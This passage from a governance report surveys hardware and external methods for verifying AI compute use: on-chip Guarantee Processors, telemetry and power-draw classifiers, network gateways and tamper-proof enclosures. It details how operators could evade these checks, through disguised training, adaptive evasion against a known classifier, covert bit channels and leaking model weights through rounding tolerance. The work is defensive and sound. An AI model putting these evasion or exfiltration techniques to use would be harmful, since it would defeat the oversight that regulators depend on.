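If an outside authority approves the connections, it also learns the size of the cluster, which no single component can reveal today. However, an attacker who compromised the Guarantee Processor would have the session key of every device that sends data to it, and could use those keys to read the traffic or forge messages from those devices.

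A network card would be an incomplete interlock, because the CPU sends instructions to the GPUs inside the server, and the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack can exchange data over NVLink without using a network card. Petrie and Aarne's design allows an enclosure around a whole rack, which auditors could treat as one very large chip. But the Guarantee Processor would then depend on memory reads to check anything that happened inside the rack.

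It is unclear how far a Guarantee Processor could trust what it reads from the GPU. In their interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) thought it could rely on the traffic passing through it and on its own clock, but they were less sure about the GPU's memory contents and usage figures.

### What encryption would cost

The interlock has to encrypt data as fast as the chip sends it. Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate for the H100 using AES-256 encryption. This takes about 50 operations per byte, and checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of the chip's computing power needed is therefore:

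share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

The last figure is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second. The cost depends heavily on which traffic the interlock encrypts:

| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the processor and its memory | 3,000 | About 11% |
| NVLink, to other GPUs | 900 | About 3% |
| PCIe, to the server and wider network | 128 | About 0.5% |

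(The printed calculation for PCIe repeats the memory figure by mistake, but 128 gigabytes per second gives the stated result.)

Encrypting NVLink and PCIe traffic would fit within the 5 per cent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne think operators would accept under regulation, but encrypting memory traffic would not. Dedicated circuits could reduce these costs. An interlock would need encryption similar to that on NVIDIA's Blackwell links, but with the Guarantee Processor controlling who receives the keys.

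Leaving the data unencrypted and checking random blocks for alterations would take less computation. If the receiver checked one block in 100, an operator who altered 300 blocks would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection. But anyone with access to the cable could read the data.

### Recognising work automatically

Once the Guarantee Processor has the data, it must check whether the work complies with the rules. Automatic scanning, in which a program looks for patterns typical of training, is the easiest method for developers because they don't have to change anything.

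In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well this works with nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Taking the readings did not measurably slow the GPUs, whereas an earlier system that used one of NVIDIA's profiling tools made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

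Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with other work or imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It detected most disguises well, but its accuracy was only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest ones, and a cheat would choose one of those.

The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the work that was not training. If it checked 1,000 chips once each and none were training, it would raise about 31 false alarms. Repeating the check would help only if the errors were random, but an unusual program might set off the alarm every time.

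These results assume that the operator can't alter the readings, so the hardware would have to protect them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a fallback for chips that an auditor can't trust, which is to infer how busy a GPU is from delays in test calculations and memory access.

Even if the readings are genuine, an operator who has a copy of the classifier can keep changing a program until it passes. Petrie and Aarne suggest rescanning old logs whenever the classifier improves, so that a cheating operator can never be sure a disguised program will stay undetected. This might deter a covert adversary, but it would not deter one who cheats openly.

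### Declaring every calculation

In a more exact method, the operator declares each operation, such as multiplying two matrices or sending a block of data to another chip. The Guarantee Processor checks the declarations and joins them into a compute graph, a record of how each block of data came from earlier ones.

For a fixed calculation, the operator could declare the whole graph of operations before starting. Common AI software can already produce such graphs. But many models choose their next step based on the data, as mixture-of-experts models do when they send text to different sub-networks. For these, the operator would declare each operation as the chip performed it. The graph would then include only the operations that happened, so nobody would have to predict what the program might do.

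The operator could lie, so the Guarantee Processor would recompute a random part of each result. Petrie and Aarne want it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU, which would let it repeat about half a per cent of the work.

Recomputing a sample of the chip's results would catch crude lies. Suppose the operator declares a matrix multiplication with a million results, and the Guarantee Processor recomputes 5,000 of them. If the chip had multiplied different matrices, nearly all 5,000 would fail to match. If the operator had altered only 100 of the million results, the check would have about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one. The check would also have to tolerate honest rounding differences, so an operator could hide some small changes within that tolerance.

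The Guarantee Processor also has to read the inputs and results at the correct moments, which is harder to get right. An operator who could falsify those reads might make a false declaration appear true. Petrie and Aarne leave open how difficult this would be if the Guarantee Processor were in the network card. Even an accurate graph is only a list of mathematical steps, so another program would have to detect training or a forbidden technique in it.

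### The size of the log

Petrie and Aarne guess that a chip might run 10 kernels per second and that a description of each would take up 1 kilobyte, so each chip would add 10 kilobytes per second to the log. One chip's entries would be easy to store, since 100 days would produce only 86 gigabytes. But if every chip kept a copy of the log for a cluster of 100,000 chips, each copy would grow by 1 gigabyte per second. With a million chips, it would grow by 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can record it.

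The guess of 10 kernels per second also looks low, because many GPU kernels finish in less than a millisecond. At 1,000 kernels per second, the log for 100,000 chips would grow by 100 gigabytes per second. Training repeats similar steps, so the operator could probably greatly compress the log, but the Guarantee Processors would still have to check the entries.

For most rules, they would have to split that analysis among themselves. Each could examine its part of the graph and pass on a summary, perhaps whenever the operator saved a snapshot of the weights.

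A restricted programming framework would avoid much of this work. Developers could reach the chips only through a fixed set of commands, which might require them to state a model's size or might leave out forbidden operations. This would produce few false alarms, because most forbidden programs would not run. But developers would have to rewrite their software, and the framework might not allow a researcher's new training method. Adapting a popular tool such as PyTorch would be less disruptive, though its developers did not design it to resist attack.

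### Counting operations across many chips

A limit on training compute doesn't require the full graph. The Guarantee Processors can use Petrie and Aarne's running counts instead. The log travels with the data, and the receiver keeps the higher count for each chip. Before a job starts, the operator switches every chip off and on again to erase its memory. Each interlock then gives itself a new session number and resets its count to zero.

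The earlier example had two chips, A and B. Here a third, C, combines their results:

| Event | Log sent or held | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 and sends the result back to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A performs 500 more and sends the result to C | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | 3,500 |
| B performs 800 more and sends the result to C | A: 2,000; B: 1,800 | 3,800 |
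| C combines the two results | A: 2,500; B: 1,800 | 4,300 |

Adding the last two incoming totals would give 7,300, which counts 3,000 shared operations twice. Keeping the higher count for each chip gives the correct total of 4,300.

Each entry takes up 28 bytes, so the log for the 29,000-chip run would be about 0.8 megabytes. That is tiny compared with a gigabyte of training updates, but it would nearly double the size of a one-megabyte message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could combine the counts for groups of chips to keep the log short.

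A chip may also keep working while it sends a long message, and that work could affect the end of the message after the log has gone out. The interlock would therefore add an allowance for this work to the count in advance and stop the transmission if the chip exceeded the allowance.

The total covers all work that could have influenced the result. If an operator ran an unrelated job first and didn't restart the chips, that job would count too. But if a chip generated practice solutions for a model and sent none of them on, its work would be missing from the total. The European Commission's definition can include discarded training data, so a total based on that definition could differ from this one even if everyone were honest.

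This approach works only if each interlock correctly counts its own chip's operations. The interlock could read performance counters, examine the kernels sent to the chip, or estimate the count from power use, but each method has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Prototypes and the remaining work

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They wanted to give other researchers a starting point and did not expect the device to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype was measuring power use at high resolution, which gives far less access to a chip's internal state than reading its memory would.

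Petrie and Aarne think developing a version for leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. Combining the parts and fitting them into working data centres would take further effort, which they consider the most uncertain step. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the main wave of data-centre construction.

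### False alarms and developers' own debugging

An honest developer may have to reveal a trade secret to explain a program that was flagged by mistake. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer instead write a small, harmless program that sets off the same alarm. This would prove that the classifier makes mistakes, but not that the original alarm was one of them.

Debugging creates another conflict, because an engineer looking for a fault may want to stop a chip and change its memory, but a cheating operator could use the same access to insert undeclared data. One of Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals is to interfere with debugging as little as possible. They also propose tools that would translate existing GPU programs into declarations, so developers would not have to write them by hand.

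*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that small clusters with slow outside connections might not need detailed checks, so developers could debug freely there. But some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, and engineers would have to find those under the full rules.

### Rules that a chip cannot check

Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea was that the chips would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, without any authority needing to know where they were or who owned them. The 2025 proposal drops this as probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip searching for flaws in a computer system does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. No one can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a processor to test for one when the operator is trying to cheat.

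For vague rules like these, the proposal relies on people instead. An auditor's representative could read the detailed receipts under supervision, and an AI system might one day take over this role and reveal only its conclusion. Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could provide evidence about the user's intentions. These methods would expose more of the developer's work than a simple certificate would.

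A developer could get around even a precise compute limit by training several models separately, each just under the limit, and later using them as parts of one system. The Guarantee Processors would detect no traffic linking the training runs. The proposal relies on the intuition, not backed by measurement, that a system of smaller parts should be weaker than one large model, so a somewhat lower limit could make up for the difference.

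### Manufacturers' cooperation

Building in a Guarantee Processor would require chip designers to sign any new firmware and share details of their products. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card partly because it reduces, but does not remove, this dependence on chip designers. When they wrote, NVIDIA would also have had to lift its block on memory reads in confidential mode. Large cloud companies have their own network cards and encryption, which would be expensive to replace.

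Manufacturers may have a commercial reason to help. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that chips with built-in checks could be easier to export widely, because sellers would still have some assurance about how the chips are used. Customers already pay for confidential computing, which requires some of the same encryption and signed reports.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes an alternative design that does not need a chip both sides trust. Simple devices record hashes of network traffic, and separate, isolated computers later check a random sample of the records. Reading the chip's memory is optional. This design provides less access to the chip's internal state than the Guarantee Processor does, but its devices are easier to inspect and need less help from chip manufacturers.

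## How much can be verified from outside the chip?

Checks inside the chip depend on special firmware, new hardware or the manufacturer's help. An auditor can avoid much of this dependence by measuring the electricity the chips use and the data that passes in and out of them. An operator who trains a secret model has to power the chips, and will usually want to get the model or its answers out of the building.

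### A checkpoint on the data centre's network links

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a Secure Gateway Device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would record hashes of the data passing through and remove hidden messages that the hashes could not expose.

Network software can hide messages in the connection details it is free to choose, such as the port number, which tells a computer which program should receive a reply. A program that uses port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1 sends one secret bit with every connection. At 1,000 connections a second, it can send about 10 megabytes a day.

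The gateway would handle outgoing data like this:

1. In advance, the operator's and auditor's devices each commit to a random number and then reveal it. The gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. When a packet of data arrives, the gateway overwrites the freely chosen fields in its header with these random numbers. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program.
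3. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in the timing.
4. The auditor's processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the auditor only the hashes.
5. An optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, gives the operator a copy of those hashes. The operator computes the same hashes from its own data to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
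6. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the operator has to load the original data into a secure cluster that replays the work.

The auditor's processor could still leak secrets by varying when it sends each hash, so the operator's equipment re-times the hashes, and another splitter lets the auditor confirm that they arrived unaltered. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, only the splitters, which contain no electronics and are easy to inspect.

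A hash can also reveal a very short message. If each packet holds one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the auditor can hash every possible token in advance and look up which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could recover ordinary text shorter than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

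An operator running 100,000 GPUs at full speed to answer requests would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of original data a year, under deliberately wasteful assumptions. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of such a data centre.

So far the gateway is only a design with a feasibility estimate. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record trades, and researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second. They expect a hardware demonstration to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

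### What could still get out

If the gateway worked as intended, an operator could not easily take a secretly trained model out of the building. The operator also could not sell the model's answers, because they would fail the replay. But the operator could still train the model inside and send out a short result.

The largest remaining leak is through the answers of declared models, where the tolerance for rounding errors leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is answering requests and the operator controls all the answers.

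Exact replay would close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues think it is becoming practical for answering requests. They mention that DeepSeek has released software that makes calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to log details such as how many requests each chip processed together.

An operator could also send a message by choosing where to cut an answer short and blaming a hardware fault. At normal failure rates, the same cluster could send only about 1,000 bits a day this way, which is far too slow for stealing a model but enough for a few encryption keys.

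The gateway does not limit incoming hidden messages, because users' prompts can contain almost anything. It also has to be the only way for data to leave, so guards and sensors must rule out secret cables, radio transmitters and signals sent along power lines.

### Taps between chips

To find work whose results never leave the building, an auditor could tap the cables between chips and look for the exchange of updates typical of training. O'Gara and colleagues list such patterns among the possible signs of a frontier-scale training run, along with the number of chips and steady use near peak speed.

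The main obstacle is the amount of data. The 100,000 GPUs in the storage estimate send out about 40 gigabytes per second in total, while NVLink can carry 900 gigabytes per second for a single H100. Holding packets back to clean them would also slow the chips down. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests combining optical splitters, which copy the light without delaying it, with devices that record only random samples. The engineering firm Amodo Design is still testing whether splitters work well enough at these speeds.

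For chips that only answer requests, the same design draws the boundary around a pod of a few hundred chips. The heaviest traffic stays inside the pod, and the taps cover only the slower links that carry requests, answers and files. A large training run does not fit in one pod, so the auditor would have to tap the fast links or draw the boundary around the whole cluster.

The closest experimental evidence comes from on-chip readings, not taps. Rahman and Tajdari tried four ways of disguising training spread over several GPUs, and their classifier detected each at least 99.6 per cent of the time. They used at most eight GPUs, so the result may not hold for thousands.

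### Recognising training from a chip's power supply

Power sensors are easier to fit than taps on fast links. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished between model training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models not in its training data.

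Training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's weights, which a chip that is only answering requests never does. During an update, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power use briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, as 95 per cent intervals across the 17 models:

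| Disguise | Classifier trained on undisguised work only | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting each weight update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with answering requests | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing in training that updates only a small set of added weights | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The last disguise works best because the updates are short. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to look for the brief dip in power, which raised detection to 98–100 per cent. An operator who knew about the rule would try to hide the dip as well. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the full model.

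Knowing how the detector works makes cheating considerably easier. Rahman and Tajdari gave the evading side a copy of their earlier classifier, which used on-chip readings. One program trained only while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30 per cent, and switched to other work when the estimate rose above that. Another ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. These tactics escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After they retrained the classifier on these tactics, it detected them every time, but a cheat could then look for new ones.

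The operator can tamper with on-chip readings, but not with readings from a probe that the auditor owns and guards. An operator who wants to cheat the probe-based check therefore has to change the workload itself and accept slower training.

### Checking power against the declared work

A detector can also learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on an H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter language model. The detector learned from recordings of the chip reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle, with no examples of training.

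The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of those hours and answered requests for only about half an hour.

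An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector raised alarms almost constantly while the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs. Such a detector could suit a data centre that runs a few approved services, but not a research laboratory whose programs change every day.

The recordings of declared work must also be complete and accurate. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second windows. Adding 18 windows of training to them was enough for the best-disguised training to escape detection completely, and the detector gave no sign that anything was wrong. An auditor would therefore have to supervise the recordings and later test the detector with known training. That training should be well disguised, because the corrupted detector still caught ordinary training.

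The recordings should also cover several days. In a rough check, a detector given a short recording from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

### One meter for a whole site

Metering the site's main power supply would take far less work than fitting and guarding a probe on every chip. Large training runs usually follow a cycle of about a second, in which the chips use high power while calculating and less while exchanging updates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that can track this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down.

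In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. An ordinary meter would work if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

Of the eight disguises Kimpson and colleagues tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

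Real sites may be harder to monitor than simulated ones. Large batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm entirely, and an honest operator might install them because power swings cause problems for the electricity grid. Other equipment with a regular cycle could also set off the detector.

### How much hidden work can a power meter rule out?

Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a 16-bit operation on NVIDIA A100 GPUs used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros, for example, uses little energy. An operator could do its declared work with numbers that need less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

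The hidden work, as a share of the chip's full 16-bit capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = (h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) + P ÷ F) ÷ r<sub>hidden</sub>

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation. P is the uncertainty in the chip's background power, 41.2 watts, and F is its peak speed of 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The lowest-energy hidden operations, in 8-bit arithmetic, use 0.51 picojoules each (r<sub>hidden</sub>). The time limit includes a factor of 2 because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

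In the worst case, the declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity, and under either limit the auditor could not rule out hidden work equal to about 116 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity. This figure combines extremes that a single program may not be able to reach together. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

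More information narrows the range. Each row below adds to the ones above it:

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Hidden work that remains possible |
|---|---|
| Energy used, and the number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity |
| Energy per operation, from rerunning the declared work at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work resembles a real language-model calculation | 7.1% |
| The chip's background power is that of a chip in use | 5.9% |

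Rerunning the work helps only if the auditor knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking it from outside is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, the auditor cannot rule out covert computation of about 100 per cent. If even the 5.9 per cent figure applied to the earlier example of 10,000 GPUs, an operator could secretly perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 20 days.

### Fitting the parts together on existing hardware

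Detecting training may also become less useful. Ansari points out that models increasingly gain ability from extra computation while answering requests, so a rule aimed only at training could miss important advances. Training and answering requests may also become harder to tell apart.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore aims to identify individual pieces of work. Its author, Naci Cankaya, also led the work on the gateway. An auditor could check a user's request like this:

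1. The request enters a pod of chips and the answer leaves. Taps hash the traffic in both directions.
2. The operator stores the traffic along with a manifest, a list that matches the hashes to requests and files.
3. The auditor later picks hashes at random and sends its choice through a link that carries data in only one direction.
4. The operator loads the matching data into a small isolated cluster inside its own data centre. The cluster contains at least three separate systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party.
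5. Each system replays the work and checks it against the rules, for example by looking up the model on an approved list.
6. If the systems agree, a short result goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

To limit hidden work inside the pod, the auditor would compare the replayed work with what the pod's chips could have done in the same time. The auditor could also use an optional memory challenge to check for a hidden model. The auditor fills the pod's memory with random data, then asks for random pieces and times the replies. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching from another server takes 1 or 2 microseconds. Correct, fast replies would show that the random data was still there, leaving no room for a hidden model.

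Filling the main memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the solid-state drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's in this way.

The design relies heavily on physical security. Guards or cameras would watch everyone who entered and every device they touched, and sensors would monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Jammers and power-line filters would be used to try to keep any secret channel below about 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. The isolated cluster needs stricter protection because the auditor's equipment handles the operator's secrets there. It might fill only three racks, which would make it easier to guard.

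The draft's targets are installation within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Some parts still need development, and nobody has yet built the header-cleaning device in the form a treaty would probably require, with its logic fixed in hardware.

### Outside and inside observation compared

| Method | Time to retrofit | What it can establish | What the auditor could learn | What needs guarding |
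|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps at the site's boundary | Weeks or months is the goal, once developed | Which data crossed the boundary | Hashes, and roughly how much traffic there was | The whole site |
| Taps between chips | Unclear until splitters are proven | Which data the chips exchanged | Hashes, if built like the gateway | Every tapped cable |
| Probe on each chip's supply | Available parts, but one probe per chip | The type of work, within seconds | Possible clues to the model's design | Every probe and power cable |
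| Meter on the site's supply | Probably short | Whether a large training run is under way | When large runs start and stop | The meter and all other power sources |
| On-chip counters | Already present, but not secure | The type and rough amount of work | Clues to the model's design | The chip's firmware and the path of the readings |
| Guarantee Processor | Perhaps 2 to 4 years in a network card, longer in the chip | Details of each calculation | Only a certificate, if it works as intended | The sealed case around each chip |

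Outside devices could probably be ready sooner and need less help from chip manufacturers, but someone has to make sure the operator doesn't bypass them. Even Kimpson's probe missed the current the H200 drew through its slot in the server. Guarding the cables may be practical in a country that allows inspectors into its data centres, but outside devices would offer little assurance where inspectors can't enter.

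These methods also expose some of the operator's secrets to the auditor's equipment. The boundary taps send out only hashes, but the replay needs the model and users' data. A probe that takes millions of readings a second collects far more than the auditor needs, so it would be safer to analyse the readings on site and release only the alarms.

An auditor could use a power meter to decide which network records to check. If a site's power use looked like training on a night when the operator had declared that it was only serving requests, the auditor could challenge the hashes from those hours first, instead of sampling the whole month evenly.

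## How can both sides trust the hardware that does the measuring?

Every check described so far depends on a device that measures or records something, whether it is the AI chip itself, a power probe or a Guarantee Processor. The device may sit in the operator's building for years, so the auditor has to worry that the operator has altered it. The operator has to worry that the supplier could misuse it, because a device that can read a chip's memory could also copy the model inside, and one that can stop a chip could shut down a data centre in a crisis.

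Operators have some reason to be suspicious. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, a telecommunications chip that had a built-in way for government agencies to listen in. According to O'Gara and colleagues, worries about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from being widely used. More recently, China has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors (hidden means of access) in its AI chips.

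Seals and sensors can help against a cheating operator, but not against a spying function built into the device from the start. Protecting against that requires examining how the device was designed and made.

### Seals, cameras and sensing meshes

A tamper-evident device shows an inspector that someone has opened it. Nuclear inspectors use seals and round-the-clock cameras to detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt, partly because data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but an operator would struggle to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

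If each chip in the 29,000-chip cluster has its own sealed case, random inspections have the same odds as random snapshots, so 300 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding tampering that affects 1 per cent of the cases. If the operator has opened only ten cases, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and the operator might report those ten as lost. Seals therefore work well against cheating that requires many altered chips, such as hiding a large training run, but poorly against an attack that requires only one, such as extracting a key.

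A sensing mesh can detect an intrusion as it happens. A thin conductor runs back and forth through the walls of the case, and a circuit inside keeps measuring the conductor's electrical properties. A drill that cuts or moves the conductor changes the reading. Another design fills the case with radio waves and measures how they reflect, but when Petrie and Aarne wrote, one prototype had been tested only with metal probes.

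Some attacks don't require a hole in the enclosure. An attacker can replace a chip's firmware and then disturb its power supply just as Secure Boot checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection, this can make the check pass. Better enclosures therefore also have sensors for sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and for radiation and laser light. These sensors need constant power, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries, or even a continuous power supply during shipping.

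### Keys that depend on the enclosure

No two meshes are exactly alike, because manufacturing always leaves tiny differences. A device can measure those differences when it starts and use them to calculate a secret key that unlocks its other secrets. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurements change, the calculation gives the wrong key, and the device can no longer sign reports. A mesh used this way is a type of physically unclonable function (PUF), and it protects the secrets without a battery while the device is off.

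Calculating the key can take seconds, but stopping some attacks on a running device requires a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which the same circuit monitors the mesh after start-up and erases the key if it detects an intrusion. An attacker with a fine probe or a laser might also read the key from wires inside the device, so a designer would try to place those wires where nobody could reach them without destroying the mesh.

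Losing the key doesn't necessarily stop the AI chip from working. A designer could encrypt the chip's firmware with the key so that the chip couldn't start without it. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker with just one unencrypted copy of the firmware could unlock all of the attacker's chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

### Enclosures that erase keys or disable the chip

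A tamper-responsive enclosure acts as soon as it detects an intrusion. The milder response is to erase the keys and any confidential data, which protects the model from thieves and prevents the attacker from signing false reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that auditors can investigate any chip that stops sending it.

The harsher response is to destroy the chip. Manufacturers could fairly easily add large capacitors to existing designs to release a surge of electricity into the chip. New chips could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A more experimental option is a layer of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits beneath it.

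| Protection | What happens when someone opens the device | Adversary it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | The intrusion leaves evidence | Covert | Inspectors need access to see the evidence |
| Sensing mesh | An alarm goes off | Covert, or open if the alarm disables the chip | Needs constant power |
| Enclosure-derived key | The device can't sign reports | Covert | The AI chip may still work |
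| Key erasure | The secrets disappear | Covert, including thieves | The AI chip may still work |
| Permanent disablement | The AI chip stops working | Open | A false alarm destroys the chip |

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip instead of relying on a single case. Each block would check for a valid licence, so an attacker would have to defeat blocks all over the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5 per cent to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for good defences against voltage and side-channel attacks.

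### The FIPS 140 precedent, and the problem of heat

For decades, manufacturers have sold sealed processors that protect cryptographic keys. A US government standard, FIPS 140, rates them on four levels. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices on sale had the top rating, level 4. IBM and a company called Private Machines made them. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model.

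This precedent is encouraging but limited. The makers publish little about how their enclosures work because secrecy is part of the defence, but rival states would each want to examine the design. Petrie and Aarne also think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown.

AI chips also give off far more heat than the smart cards and small controllers on which most tamper research has focused. An NVIDIA B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. A mesh between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A case around both would have to release heat but keep tools out. Air could pass through a metal foam with no straight path to the chip, or liquid could circulate inside the case and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Baker and colleagues list suitable tamper-proof server enclosures among the hardware that still needs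 to be developed.

### Repairs and false alarms in a large cluster

Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours a GPU runs. At that rate, a cluster of 29,000 chips would have about 14 failures a day. Some might need only a restart, but replacing a part would mean opening a sealed case. An operator could use a repair to hide tampering, so an auditor might have to watch each repair or inspect the device afterwards.

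Sealing a whole rack would be quicker to arrange than sealing each chip, but repairs would be a bigger problem. A rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure about every 29 days, or 38 in three years. If a quarter of those were permanent, the rack would lose nine or ten GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the rack. Spares are easier to use in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's clusters, where chips pass data to their neighbours and a dead chip leaves a gap.

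O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips, but they give no rate. Suppose each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years. The 29,000-chip cluster would then have about eight a day. If each alarm only erased keys, an auditor could inspect the chip and approve new keys, though the training run might stop each time. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the operator would lose about 800 chips in 100 days, worth $24 million or nearly 3 per cent of the value of all the chips.

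### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard. Companies are most likely to attack firmware or disguise their work, and existing security features can make both difficult. Well-funded groups could also buy equipment for voltage and side-channel attacks. States have laboratories that can rewire a chip's circuits with an ion beam, but even a state could hardly do this to thousands of chips. Ansari concludes that cheating only has to cost companies and private groups more than complying, while tampering by states has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections.

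This argument is convincing when cheating requires many altered chips. It is weaker for stolen keys, because a cheater can sign any number of false reports with one key, and because Shen and Qin's attack on AMD processors needed only software. It also depends on inspectors being able to keep returning.

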